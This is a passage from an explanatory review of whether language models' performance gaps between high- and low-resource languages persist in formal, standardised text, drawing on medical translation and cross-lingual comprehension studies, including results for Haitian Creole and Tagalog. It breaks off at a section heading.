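# Do language models' gaps between high- and low-resource languages persist in formal, standardised text?

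## Resource levels, performance gaps and kinds of text

Large language models learn to produce and analyse text from very large collections of writing. They usually perform best in English, somewhat worse in other languages with a great deal of digital text, such as Spanish, and far worse in languages with little of it, such as Yoruba. Researchers call the well-supplied languages high-resource and the poorly supplied ones low-resource. Some recent studies, including a 2026 study of medical translation, find almost no difference between these groups when the text is formal and follows a fixed pattern. Other researchers think that the difference persists in such text, or that faulty tests created much of it.

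A clinic or a relative might ask a model to translate a leaflet about a childhood vaccine, and a family's messages about that vaccine, into Spanish and into Haitian Creole, which nearly everyone in Haiti speaks. The leaflet has sentences such as "Your child may have a mild fever for one or two days," while the messages have half-sentences, nicknames, jokes and spellings that no dictionary lists. The model has been trained on plenty of Spanish of both kinds, but on far less Haitian Creole and perhaps very little Creole chat. Researchers disagree about whether models now translate the leaflet as well into Creole as into Spanish and, if they do, what that implies for the messages.

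### Why the data are unequal

Developers take most of their training text from the web, often through Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. In *BYOL*, a paper on adding languages to existing models, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 90% of Common Crawl text comes from twenty languages. People speak more than 7,000. English started with a large lead, and the imbalance reinforces itself. *Structural Silence* (2026) describes a cycle in which languages with more web text get better models, better models attract users and research money, and these lead to further development.

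People also do not write online in every language they speak. Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, quote earlier work on Indigenous communities where English and Spanish have displaced the local language in technology and chat. So the shortage may be worst in everyday writing, such as messages between family members.

Scarce training data lowers performance because a model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text and adjusting itself after each mistake. A word that appears twice in the training data gives the model two chances to learn how it behaves. The structure of some languages makes this worse. Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, has such complex words that many of them occur only once or a few times even in a large collection. Where writers have not settled on one spelling, the few examples of a word are split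 among several forms.

*Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), names two limits on low-resource languages: too little text, and text that represents the language and its speakers badly. Zamir and colleagues add that a model's overall performance tends to fall as it covers more languages, and that the software that splits text into pieces for the model handles underrepresented languages inefficiently, which makes answers slower and more expensive.

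A model can carry over what it has learned in one language to another, which can make up for some of the shortage of text. Zamir and colleagues count this transfer, along with a language's structure and script, among the factors that determine how hard it is to approach English performance. Haitian Creole, which takes most of its vocabulary from French, may well benefit. The amount of text is therefore an imperfect guide to performance, and the gap could conceivably be small in some documents even where data are scarce.

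The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, dated 21 August 2026, reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while the languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. It says AI systems serve "billions of people" less accurately as a result. The report measures the supply of text and gives no model scores, so this figure is best read as the number of people exposed to a gap. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* classifies languages differently. It includes Hindi and Chinese among those in which AI works well, and still counts 4 billion people whose languages and local conditions AI represents poorly.

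### Measures of resource level

A language's resource level is how much usable digital text and how many language tools, such as spellcheckers and dictionaries, exist for it. Researchers usually sort languages into high, medium and low resource levels, but they do not all measure the same thing.

The simplest measure of a language's resource level is its share of Common Crawl. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives the shares of six languages in the January 2025 archive, with a label for each language.

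| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Label |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.37% | high-resource |
| Spanish | 4.64% | high-resource |
| French | 4.52% | high-resource |
| Arabic | 0.66% | medium-resource |
| Hindi | 0.20% | medium-resource |
| Yoruba | 0.0009% | extremely low-resource |

English has roughly 48,000 times the share of Yoruba. Spanish, which everyone counts as high-resource, has about a ninth of the share of English.

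These percentages describe one archive, and other counts of the web differ. W3Techs (2026), a service that surveys websites, found English on 49.7% of sites and Spanish on 6.1% on 30 June 2026, but it counts each site once, however many pages it has. OBDILCI (2025), an observatory of languages on the internet, estimated that English made up about 20% of web content in July 2025 and Chinese 19%. Its estimate for Hindi, 3.77%, is almost nineteen times the Common Crawl share. If that estimate is right to within its stated uncertainty of 20% either way, Hindi is much scarcer in the archive that developers use than on the web as a whole.

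The other common measure of language resources is older and comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020). *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes. It counted labelled datasets (text to which people have added information, such as the grammatical role of each word) in two large catalogues and used the number of Wikipedia pages as a proxy for the amount of unlabelled text.

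| Class | Name | Data available | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | virtually none | Warlpiri, Wallisian | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Fijian | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | a small set of labelled data | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | Rising Stars | strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
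| 4 | Underdogs | much unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | plenty of both | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Keet and Khumalo (2023), in *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks*, point out that the scheme omits some 5,000 languages and that a count of this sort always overlooks something. The scheme lists Mboshi, a language of Congo-Brazzaville, under only one spelling, so a search for that spelling misses papers that use another.

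Arabic is in class 5 of the Joshi scheme with English and Spanish, although its share of Common Crawl is a seventh of Spanish's and Ojewale and colleagues label it medium. Hindi's label also varies between schemes. *MLAIRE* (2026), a paper on multilingual search, treats classes 4 and 5 as high-resource, and its high-resource list includes Hindi and Basque, which other researchers still called low-resource in 2025. *MMLU-ProX* (2025), a multilingual knowledge test, uses the Joshi scheme to rank its languages and puts Serbian above Italian and Russian, although Serbian has fewer web pages than either.

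Several researchers have therefore proposed alternatives. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for adjusting the classes to the amount of Common Crawl text. Zamir and colleagues instead classify languages by their word counts in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection drawn from Common Crawl. They class languages with up to 5 million words as extremely low-resource, up to 2 billion as low, up to 100 billion as medium, and more than that as high. Icelandic has many words in the collection for its small population, while Saraiki and Kituba have few despite having millions of speakers each. Machine translation specialists instead count parallel data (sentences paired with their translations), and one widely used cut-off classes a language as low-resource if it has fewer than a million public pairs. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) revisits that definition and looks for one that tracks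 translation quality more closely.

In *ABAQUS*, the broadest attempt so far to measure resource levels, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on six resources: text collections, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and parallel data. The scores agree with the Joshi order in 96.2% of comparisons between languages of different classes, but the classes account for only 61% of the variation in scores, and scores within class 0 alone range from 0 to 60. Indonesian, in Joshi's class 3, ranks 11th overall. Malay scores 24, largely because researchers label data from the whole Malay-Indonesian continuum with the code for Indonesian.

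Massoud and Ahmadi also compared their measures with how well language software performs. For translation in 807 languages, the best single predictor was the number of large text collections that include a language, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (1 means the rankings match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated). The combined index had a correlation of 0.37. For reading comprehension in 112 languages, the best predictor was parallel data, at 0.69. These correlations are moderate, and the translation test consisted of Bible verses, which are very different from leaflets or chat messages.

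Some critics object to the term "low-resource" itself. Massoud and Ahmadi found it, or a similar term, applied to 1,073 languages, which have anywhere from a few hundred speakers to over a billion. Nigatu and colleagues read 150 papers that use the term and found that it can mean a lack of labelled data, of any data, of speakers with access to devices and online platforms, of standard spelling, or of basic tools. Cherokee and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, are both in class 1. Cherokee is endangered, with about 2,000 speakers, but has better digital support than Kalaallisut, which has some 50,000 speakers and is used in schools. More text would help Kalaallisut, whereas Cherokee first needs new speakers. Nigatu and colleagues ask researchers to name the missing resource, and Keet and Khumalo would replace the low/high split with five levels based on eleven features of a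 language's situation. For the study of leaflets, a finding about "low-resource languages" therefore means little unless one knows which languages the researchers tested and what those languages lack.

### Three ways to state a gap

A performance gap is the difference in a model's score between two languages, or two groups of languages, on the same task. The score may be the percentage of questions answered correctly or, for translations, an automatic measure such as BLEU (overlap of wording), LaBSE (closeness of meaning) or COMET (a prediction of human ratings). Researchers report gaps in at least three ways, and the results can look very different.

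Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers questions about two kinds of text.

| | English | Spanish | Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflets | 96 | 94 | 91 |
| Chat messages | 90 | 80 | 62 |

Haitian Creole scores 5 points below English on leaflets and 28 below on chat. Scarce data does not explain all of this gap, since Spanish, a high-resource language, also trails English, by 2 points on leaflets and 10 on chat. The net gap is a language's gap from English minus the gap of a high-resource language other than English. Measured against Spanish, Creole's net gap is 5 − 2 = 3 points on leaflets and 28 − 10 = 18 on chat. The English score cancels out, so the net gap equals the Spanish score minus the Creole score. This measure is useful when English has an advantage over every other language, for instance because the test was written in English and then translated.

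A gap between language groups is a difference between averages. Suppose French scores 92 on the leaflets and Yoruba 79. The high-resource pair, Spanish and French, then averages 93, and the low-resource pair, Creole and Yoruba, averages 85. The group gap is 8 points, although Creole is only 2 points below the high-resource average. Yoruba's low score accounts for most of the gap. Researchers may also find parity, meaning no practically important difference between groups, even though one language does badly.

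Measuring a language's gap from English or from Spanish can lead to opposite conclusions. Ojewale and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, on Belebele, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension. It scored 92.6% in English, 89.6% in Spanish and 29.7% in Yoruba, where guessing among four options would give 25%. On instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, it scored 87.6%, 56.6% and 17.8%. Yoruba's gap from English is therefore wider on the instructions than on the reading test, at 70 points against 63, which would suggest that scarce data matter more for the instructions. Its gap from Spanish is narrower, at 39 points against 60, because the model does so much worse in Spanish on the instructions, and this would suggest that scarce data matter more for the reading test. All six models that took both tests have downloadable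 weights, and Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that proprietary ones may do much better.

The size of the gap between high- and low-resource languages depends on which languages are in each group. On the reading test, one model averages 61 points more across English, French and Spanish than in Yoruba. Adding Arabic and Hindi to the high-resource group, following the Joshi classes, reduces that model's gap to 56 points.

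### Domain, register, standardisation and simplicity

The kind of text can matter as much as the amount. Keet and Khumalo report an experiment in which about 20,000 words and other units of current news were better training material for a modern isiZulu spellchecker than the Bible. The Bible is often the first long text available in a low-resource language, but its genre is seldom the one that users need. Text messages might fill the gap, but they raise privacy concerns and often mix two languages in one sentence.

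Discussions of "formal text" tend to conflate four properties: domain, register, standardisation and simplicity. Domain is what a text is about, such as health or law. Register is the style a situation calls for, from formal written prose to casual chat. Standardisation applies both to the language, through agreed spelling and grammar, and to the document, through fixed headings and stock phrases. Formal, standardised text is edited text that follows a fixed pattern and keeps to the standard form of the language. Simplicity is a separate property, found in plain declarative text, which states facts or instructions directly in short sentences with little idiom or ambiguity.

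| Text | Domain | Register | Standardised | Plain and declarative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | law | formal | yes | no |
| Vaccine leaflet | health | formal | yes | mostly |
| Doctor's free-text note | health | shorthand among colleagues | no | no |
| Family chat message | anything, here health | casual | no | sometimes |

Statutes are highly formal and standardised, but a single sentence in one may run to a hundred words, with an exception inside a condition and a term defined in another section. A vaccine leaflet for parents is also formal and follows a fixed pattern, but it is easier to read because its writers want every parent to understand it. It can still contain a hard sentence, typically the one about who should not have the vaccine.

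The doctor's note shares its domain with the leaflet but differs in most other ways. "Pt c/o SOB 3 days" is short but not plain, because the reader has to know that it means the patient complains of shortness of breath, and "SOB" has a different meaning outside medicine. Chat messages can be plain or hard to understand. "Clinic opens at nine" is casual in register and plain, while "she was out like a light after the jab lol" depends on an idiom, a British word for an injection and some knowledge of who "she" is.

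Leaflets are formal, standardised and mostly written in plain language, so we can't tell from a good result on them which of these properties helped. If formality and fixed patterns help, a model should do nearly as well on statutes in Haitian Creole as in Spanish. If plain sentences help instead, the gap should be larger for statutes and stay small for simpler chat messages. Unsettled spelling in some languages may also complicate the comparison, because translators can copy a leaflet's layout exactly and still produce a text that is standardised only in its headings.

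## The case that the gap has closed for formal text

The strongest evidence that models now translate health leaflets about as well into Haitian Creole as into Spanish comes from a group led by physicians at Stanford University. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had four models translate 22 patient documents from English into eight languages and checked the results in five ways. The models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2) were among the most capable available in late 2025.

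The group had reason to expect trouble with Haitian Creole. In 2024, Brewster and colleagues had tested ChatGPT and Google Translate on the discharge instructions hospitals give parents. Both tools did about as well as professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese but made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole.

### The documents and languages

Eleven of the 22 documents were Vaccine Information Statements, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) writes for patients. The other eleven were American Cancer Society leaflets on subjects such as treatment side effects and what to do after a diagnosis. Anyaegbuna and colleagues chose documents that already had professional translations in all eight languages. This let them compare the models with professional translators, but it also limited the study to languages that American health organisations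 already serve.

They classify languages by their share of Common Crawl: above 1% is high-resource, 0.1% to 1% is medium, and anything less is low. The low-resource group contains only Haitian Creole and Tagalog. Spanish has almost 1,500 times the share of Haitian Creole, but Haitian Creole is still some way from the bottom, with about three times the share of Yoruba.

With four models, eight languages and 22 documents, there were 704 translations to produce, and Kimi K2's content filter blocked two of them. The table gives the main results by language. LaBSE scores range from 0 to 1 and BLEU scores from 0 to 100.

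| Language | Resource level | Common Crawl share | Back-translation against the original (LaBSE) | Overlap with professional translation (BLEU) | Agreement between models (LaBSE) | English medical terms kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | high | 6.48% | 0.945 | 33.4 | 0.943 | 16.7% |
| Chinese | high | 6.18% | 0.942 | 15.5 | 0.939 | 19.1% |
| Spanish | high | 4.41% | 0.954 | 54.3 | 0.951 | 21.2% |
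| Vietnamese | high | 1.08% | 0.953 | 50.1 | 0.948 | 25.1% |
| Korean | medium | 0.80% | 0.937 | 21.7 | 0.940 | 22.2% |
| Arabic | medium | 0.67% | 0.976 | 41.6 | 0.973 | 20.2% |
| Tagalog | low | 0.008% | 0.950 | 43.8 | 0.941 | 68.2% |
| Haitian Creole | low | 0.003% | 0.955 | 37.2 | 0.934 | 24.3% |

### Five checks on the translations

The first test was back-translation. Each model translated its own output back into English in a separate session, without seeing the original, and LaBSE scored how close the two English texts were in meaning. The two low-resource languages, Tagalog and Haitian Creole, averaged 0.952, slightly higher than the 0.948 for the four high-resource languages. Anyaegbuna and colleagues print these averages without labels, but the scores by language show which group each belongs to. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.066)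 and is less than a tenth of the 0.05 they treat as meaningful, though failing to detect a gap doesn't prove there is none. Scores varied far more between models, with averages from 0.921 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.987 for Claude Opus 4.5.

The models also back-translated the professional translations, which scored between 0.928 and 0.942. Three of the four models therefore scored higher on their own translations than on the professionals'. This probably reflects the method more than the professionals' work, because a translation that stays close to the English wording is easier to turn back into the same English. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern with much older models in *Can machine translation match human expertise?*. They translated patient questionnaires into six languages and back, and GPT-4's versions averaged 0.81 on a measure of word overlap, against 0.76 for human translations.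 They still advised against replacing human translators.

The second check compared each translation directly with the professional one, and the low-resource languages did worse. They averaged 0.837 on COMET, which predicts human ratings, against 0.879 for the high-resource languages (p < 0.001). Anyaegbuna and colleagues report this in their results but not in their abstract. The gap is about eight times the difference between the best and worst of the four models, whose COMET averages range from 0.871 to 0.876.

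The group's explanation is that professional translators have more settled conventions in languages such as Spanish and Chinese, and models have seen more examples of them. A model's Creole translation may therefore give the same information as a professional's in different words. The group offers this to explain lower BLEU scores in low-resource languages, but the BLEU scores in the table average 40.5 for the two low-resource languages and 38.3 for the four high-resource ones. The explanation could still account for the COMET gap, as could a weakness in COMET itself. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a test of 30 languages, note that trained measures of this kind match human judgement less well where data are scarce. A third possibility is that the Creole and Tagalog translations really are somewhat worse. Telling these explanations apart would take bilingual readers,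 and the study had none.

The third check addressed a weakness of the first. If a model always uses the wrong Creole word for "booster" and translates that word back as "booster," the English matches the original but the Creole reader is misled. Anyaegbuna and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.1, Claude and Gemini back-translate the other models' output as well as their own. Across 1,550 matched pairs, the score changed by an average of −0.0009. Claude's translations scored 0.011 lower when other models back-translated them, while Kimi's and Gemini's scored slightly higher. The low-resource languages scored 0.948 and the high-resource ones 0.945, so the result of the first check held. This is good evidence against errors specific to one model, but the check would miss an error that several models share.

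For the fourth check, the group dropped back-translation and compared the models' translations with each other. They reasoned that if one model were making systematic mistakes, its translations would differ from the rest. Agreement was high, at 0.946 overall, but it was lowest for low-resource languages, at 0.937, compared with 0.945 for high-resource and 0.956 for medium-resource languages. These differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001) but very small. Here too, models that learned from much the same web pages could make the same mistake, and there are few pages in Haitian Creole to learn from.

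The last check was whether English words left in the translations raised their scores. Tagalog speakers often use English medical terms, and a translation that keeps "chemotherapy" and "vaccine" will look very faithful when translated back into English. The group counted how many of 213 English medical terms survived in each translation. The Tagalog translations kept 68.2%, nearly three times the share in any other language. But in the two low-resource languages together, translations that kept more terms did not score higher on LaBSE (rank correlation +0.018, p = 0.82).

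That figure combines two languages with different results. In Haitian Creole, translations with more English scored worse (a correlation of −0.380), while in Tagalog the correlation was +0.189, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.079). The correlation also compares Tagalog translations only with others that keep much of their English, so it can't show how much borrowing raises Tagalog scores overall. The case is therefore stronger for Creole than for Tagalog. Keeping English is not necessarily a fault, since a good translator will write "chemotherapy" if Filipino patients say it.

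### Contamination and the shuffled leaflets

The documents and their professional translations are public, so the models may have been trained on both. If so, a good score could come from memory, a problem known as contamination. This is a particular worry for Haitian Creole and Tagalog, since official health leaflets may make up a noticeable part of the little formal text in those languages.

Anyaegbuna and colleagues themselves raise the objection that models may have memorised the documents. They tested this by shuffling the sentences in ten documents and repeating the translations. A model reciting a memorised leaflet should do worse when the sentences are out of order. Scores did not change significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and language. Both exceptions involved Tagalog. Gemini 3 Pro improved by 3.0% (p = 0.026), which memorisation would not predict, and Claude Opus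 4.5 fell by 6.0% (p = 0.041). The group accepts that Claude may have partly memorised the Tagalog documents and advises caution about its scores in that language. With twelve comparisons, one or two could cross the threshold by chance, but a 6% fall from a score like Claude's average of 0.987 is about 0.06, more than the 0.05 that the group calls meaningful.

The test would detect a model that had memorised whole documents, but it is less able to detect one that had memorised sentences, because shuffling leaves each sentence intact and leaflets in this genre reuse the same sentences ("Ask your health care provider") many times.

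A safer approach is to use text that web crawlers could not reach. *OpenWHO* (Merx, Suominen and colleagues, 2025) takes its text from the former e-learning platform of the World Health Organization (WHO), which kept its courses behind a login. WHO experts wrote the courses and professionals translated them, so the material is formal and edited, much like a leaflet. The researchers searched Google and two large collections of web text for sentences from the courses and found only the public course descriptions, which are not part of the test.

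They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with NLLB-200, which Meta built in 2022 purely for translation and which covers about 200 languages. The test text was a course on hand hygiene in nine languages with little or moderate data, including Macedonian, Somali and Tetun, which is spoken in Timor-Leste. The main measure was chrF, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its short runs of characters overlap with those of a reference translation. In the eight languages that both systems cover (NLLB does not support Tetun), Gemini scored 55.32 and the largest version of NLLB 50.52, a lead of 4.79 points before rounding. Gemini was ahead in all eight, by 6.9 points in Somali but only 0.9 in Kazakh. In French, Russian and Spanish, Gemini, NLLB and two other language models all averaged between 59 and 62. Gemini's advantage was thus largest where data were scarce, and the gap between its scores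 for the two groups of languages was the smallest of the four systems.

Gemini's lead came mostly from reading a whole page before translating, whereas NLLB translates one sentence at a time. When the researchers gave Gemini single sentences, its lead almost disappeared, and the two systems came within 1.5 points of each other. With the full page, a model can see how a term is used elsewhere and translate it consistently, which ought to help with leaflets and other documents that repeat a small vocabulary.

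The result depends heavily on the model. The two other language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3, scored 49.38 and 48.01, below the older system, NLLB. An automatic error analysis found that Gemini mistranslated less than NLLB but left more out, and a missing warning is hard for a patient to notice. Merx and colleagues do not claim parity, and all four systems scored 7 to 12 points lower in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones.

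More recent models have moved further ahead of NLLB. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared several models with NLLB at translating English questions and answers into many languages. GPT-5.4 judged each model's translation against NLLB's without knowing which was which, and it preferred GPT-5.2-chat's 94.8% of the time across 40 languages. OpenAI made both the judge and the winning model, which may have biased the result, but hardly enough to explain so large a margin.

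### Results from newer models

A model can beat an older system in low-resource languages and still do worse in them than in Spanish. The best recent evidence on this gap in medicine is *HealMed* (2026), by the HealMed Research Team, which tested 14 models on exam questions and other medical tasks in nine languages. Two medical experts reviewed every translated item. Five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six higher-resource languages. Open models had much larger gaps, including 26.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B.

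The averages hide considerable variation. On the tasks with fixed answers, GPT-5.4 averages 84.2% in both English and Spanish, 82.7% in Swahili and 78.6% in Zulu. Defenders of this view could reasonably call the 1.5-point gap for Swahili parity, but the 5.6-point gap for Zulu is harder to dismiss. On questions that required a written answer, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher in the lower-resource group (4.35 out of 5) than in the higher-resource group (4.31). However, another model gave those marks, and *HealMed* compared its marking with that of medical experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The model and the experts barely agreed in Japanese.

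Results are similar for maths and science questions, which also tend to be formal and explicit. *DeepSEA* (2026), a test of 12 Southeast Asian languages, found that Gemini 3 Flash scored above 92% in maths and above 83% in science in every language. Burmese, Khmer and Lao still came last in question answering and summarising.

The newest and broadest figures for translation come from *Hy-MT3*, a technical report that the Chinese company Tencent published in November 2026 to introduce its own translation models. It includes results for several models released since the middle of the year. Tencent's researchers scored translations into and out of English for 33 widely supported languages and 64 with fewer resources. They used FLORES-200, a public set of professionally translated passages from sites such as Wikinews and the travel guide Wikivoyage, which are edited prose but not quite official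 text. Two automatic judges, TransRubric and GEMBA, scored the translations out of 100. Both are language models that compare a translation with a reference, but TransRubric lists errors against a set of criteria, while GEMBA gives a score directly.

| System | TransRubric, 33 languages | TransRubric, 64 lower-resource | GEMBA, 33 languages | GEMBA, 64 lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.05 | 95.13 | 93.21 | 90.83 |
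| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.17 | 93.84 | 91.80 | 88.08 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.60 | 94.12 | 92.33 | 89.41 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.12 | 79.38 | 87.50 | 78.35 |

On the first judge's scores, Claude Opus 5.5 has no gap, and the other two language models have gaps of at most 1.3 points. Microsoft Translator, a conventional commercial service, loses almost 10 points on the same sentences. This comparison covers far more languages than Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested, and it is probably the best single result supporting the view that the gap has closed in edited text.

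GEMBA gives weaker support for this case, with gaps of 2.4 to 3.7 points for the three language models. The two metrics differ much more in a separate test of translation between Mandarin and languages that include Tibetan and Uyghur, where GPT-6.1 Sol scores 92.12 on TransRubric and 71.80 on GEMBA. Tencent's researchers checked TransRubric against ten human annotators, but only on translations between Chinese and English. The scores also combine both directions, while a leaflet for patients only needs translating out of English. FLORES-200 has been public since 2022, so contamination is a problem here too.

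At least one recent test found a larger gap. Burkert and colleagues had over 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. They chose only languages with a settled written standard, so unsettled spelling can't be the main cause of any gap. Translation quality still closely followed the amount of training text, with a correlation of 0.86 between a language's score and the logarithm of its Common Crawl share. They describe a "steep low-resource penalty" that is shrinking as new models come out. This trend supports the case that the gap is narrowing, but the penalty suggests that a finding from Tagalog and Creole may not carry over to languages with even less text online, such as Fijian or Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan.

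### What the view claims and concedes

Anyaegbuna and colleagues argue that, for formal patient education material, frontier models now preserve meaning about as well when translating into Tagalog and Haitian Creole as into Spanish. They think 2025 models may have improved substantially on those that Brewster and colleagues found inadequate in Creole. However, the two studies used different documents, and Brewster and colleagues checked for clinical errors, which LaBSE does not measure.

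They also discuss US rules under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which require a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical medical documents. Speakers of less common languages may wait a long time for a translator or never get one, and the group asks whether rules based on measured performance would serve them better. The group writes that its data "cannot support relaxing human review requirements" and that patient comprehension studies would have to come first.

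The group lists other considerable limits. The study may have been too small to detect modest differences, and showing equivalence would have required a non-inferiority test, with the largest acceptable loss of quality fixed in advance. (One heading in the paper nevertheless reads "Equivalent fidelity for low-resource languages.") The automatic scores can miss an invented dose or a "do not take" mistranslated as "take." The study covered only patient education materials, not consent forms or clinical notes, and did not test translation into English, which doctors need to understand their patients. The Arabic results may not apply to the dialects that most Arabic-speaking patients in the US use.

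Several of the same researchers had proposed a more demanding standard a month earlier. According to *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different*, an article in the translation trade publication Slator, their February 2026 paper argued that translations should be tested by whether patients understand them and can act on them safely. Patients who read the machine's version should do no worse than patients who read a certified translator's. They argued that for languages with little digital text, independent bodies should have to show this before a hospital uses the tool, and they gave Haitian Creole as an example of a language where the technology starts to fail. The March study included no patients, so that test remains to be done.

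## The case that the gap persists in formal text

Anyaegbuna and colleagues based their finding of parity on automatic scores for translations out of English. Researchers who think the gap persists in formal text rely on other evidence. Some gave models professional translations of the same article in many languages and asked the same questions each time. Others had professional translators and health workers mark translations of medical documents without telling them whether a person or a machine had translated each one.

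### The same articles in eighteen languages

Scores in two languages are hard to compare because the tests often differ in more than language. The Swahili questions may be harder than the English ones, or a model may understand a Swahili passage but write its answer badly. Da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, avoided both problems by using articles from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination that publishes in more than 1,000 languages. The denomination writes the articles in English. Its translators, many of whom live or work in or near the community that speaks the language, work from a shared analysis of the source text and review each translation several times. The articles are edited, uniform in style and available in languages that most tests leave out. Unlike a vaccine leaflet, they aim to teach and persuade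 as well as inform.

Da Silva and Eicher chose 150 articles in 18 languages: English, Portuguese as a high-resource comparison, and 16 others ranging from Basque and Icelandic to Haitian Creole and Fon, spoken mainly in Benin. They tested five models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3). Each model read a whole article and answered questions about it. Only the article changed language. The questions and answers stayed in English, so a model that understood Fon but wrote it badly would not score lower for it.

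The main score, Token-F1, measures how much the words of a model's answer overlap with those of a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The main result covers only questions that require inference or an understanding of the whole article. On these, the models averaged 0.456 when they read English. Across the 16 languages they scored 0.078 lower (95% interval 0.072 to 0.084), a drop of about 17%.

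However, they also scored 0.061 lower in Portuguese than in English. The average loss across the 16 languages, counting each equally, was 0.077, which leaves a net gap of 0.016 (0.013 to 0.020). So almost four-fifths of the loss also occurs in Portuguese, which has about 250 million speakers and a great deal of digital text. The remainder, which could reflect resource level, is only about 4% of the Portuguese score, but all five models showed it. It ranged from 0.009 for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 0.022 for Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and none of the intervals included zero. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best English score (0.489) and the largest gap from English (0.101), so a model's English results are a poor guide to how well it performs in other languages.

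The gap also varies with the Joshi classes. The table leaves out Ayacucho Quechua, a Peruvian language, because the Joshi scheme does not clearly classify it.

| Joshi class | Languages tested | Average gap from English |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Portuguese, Basque | 0.063 |
| 3 | Georgian, Cebuano | 0.070 |
| 2 | Icelandic, Maltese, Haitian Creole, Swahili, Xhosa, Amharic | 0.065 |
| 1 | Nepali, Samoan, Guarani, Malagasy, Aymara | 0.085 |
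| 0 | Fon | 0.104 |

Across these 16 languages, the rank correlation between resource class and gap is −0.594 (p = 0.015), so languages with more data tend to have smaller gaps. The estimate is rough because there are so few languages, and its interval runs from −0.848 to −0.138. Having a non-Latin script made no difference to the gap. Languages whose text a common tokenizer (the software that splits text into pieces for a model) cuts into more pieces had somewhat larger gaps, but this link nearly disappeared once da Silva and Eicher controlled for resource class.

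The gap barely changes between class 4 and class 2, and most of the increase comes in the two lowest classes. Haitian Creole is in class 2, so parity between Creole and Spanish leaflets is compatible with a gap in languages that have even less text. The largest net gaps were in Ayacucho Quechua (0.059), Aymara (0.048) and Fon (0.043). The models lost about twice as much in Quechua as in Portuguese.

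Swahili is an exception. The models scored 0.016 higher reading Swahili than reading Portuguese, which is two classes above it. *HealMed* also found little or no gap in Swahili, using medical questions and different models, so the choice of articles probably doesn't explain the result.

### Why literal questions showed the largest gaps

Da Silva and Eicher sorted their questions into six levels of difficulty, from yes-or-no checks up to questions about an article's purpose. The gap between high- and low-resource languages was widest on the second-easiest level, which only requires finding a fact stated in the text.

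| Type of question | Gap from English (Token-F1) |
|---|---|
| Find a stated fact | 0.242 |
| Reorganise stated facts | 0.166 |
| Infer something from nearby sentences | 0.126 |
| Combine several paragraphs | 0.063 |
| Explain the article's purpose | 0.044 |

The table omits the yes-or-no questions, which da Silva and Eicher scored differently. When they put all the levels on a common scale, questions about reorganising facts moved slightly ahead of literal ones, but the pattern was otherwise similar. On a subset of 40 articles, the gap grew from 0.118 to 0.146 when they gave the models only the relevant paragraphs, so it didn't come from trouble finding the right place in a long article.

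These results matter for leaflets because patients mostly ask literal questions, such as how many days a fever should last or which number to call. If the gap on these questions is real, the headline figure of 0.078 understates the problem because it excludes them.

But the scoring may account for part of the gap. The reference answers are in English and come from the English articles. A model that reads the English version can copy the expected words, while a model that reads the Portuguese version has to translate and may write "high temperature" where the reference answer has "fever". Token-F1 deducts points for this correct answer. The penalty would apply to every language except English, which could explain why Portuguese does so much worse than English. It would be heaviest on literal questions, whose answers are phrases from the article. Da Silva and Eicher repeated the analysis with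 measures that give credit for similar meaning and still found a gap. The net gap is the safer figure, because Portuguese answers face the same penalty as Fon ones.

The translations might also be weaker in some languages, and a model can't recover a detail that the translator dropped. Da Silva and Eicher checked the articles for completeness and spot-checked translations in the lowest classes, but they accept that the versions are not perfectly equivalent.

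### New articles, other texts and human raters

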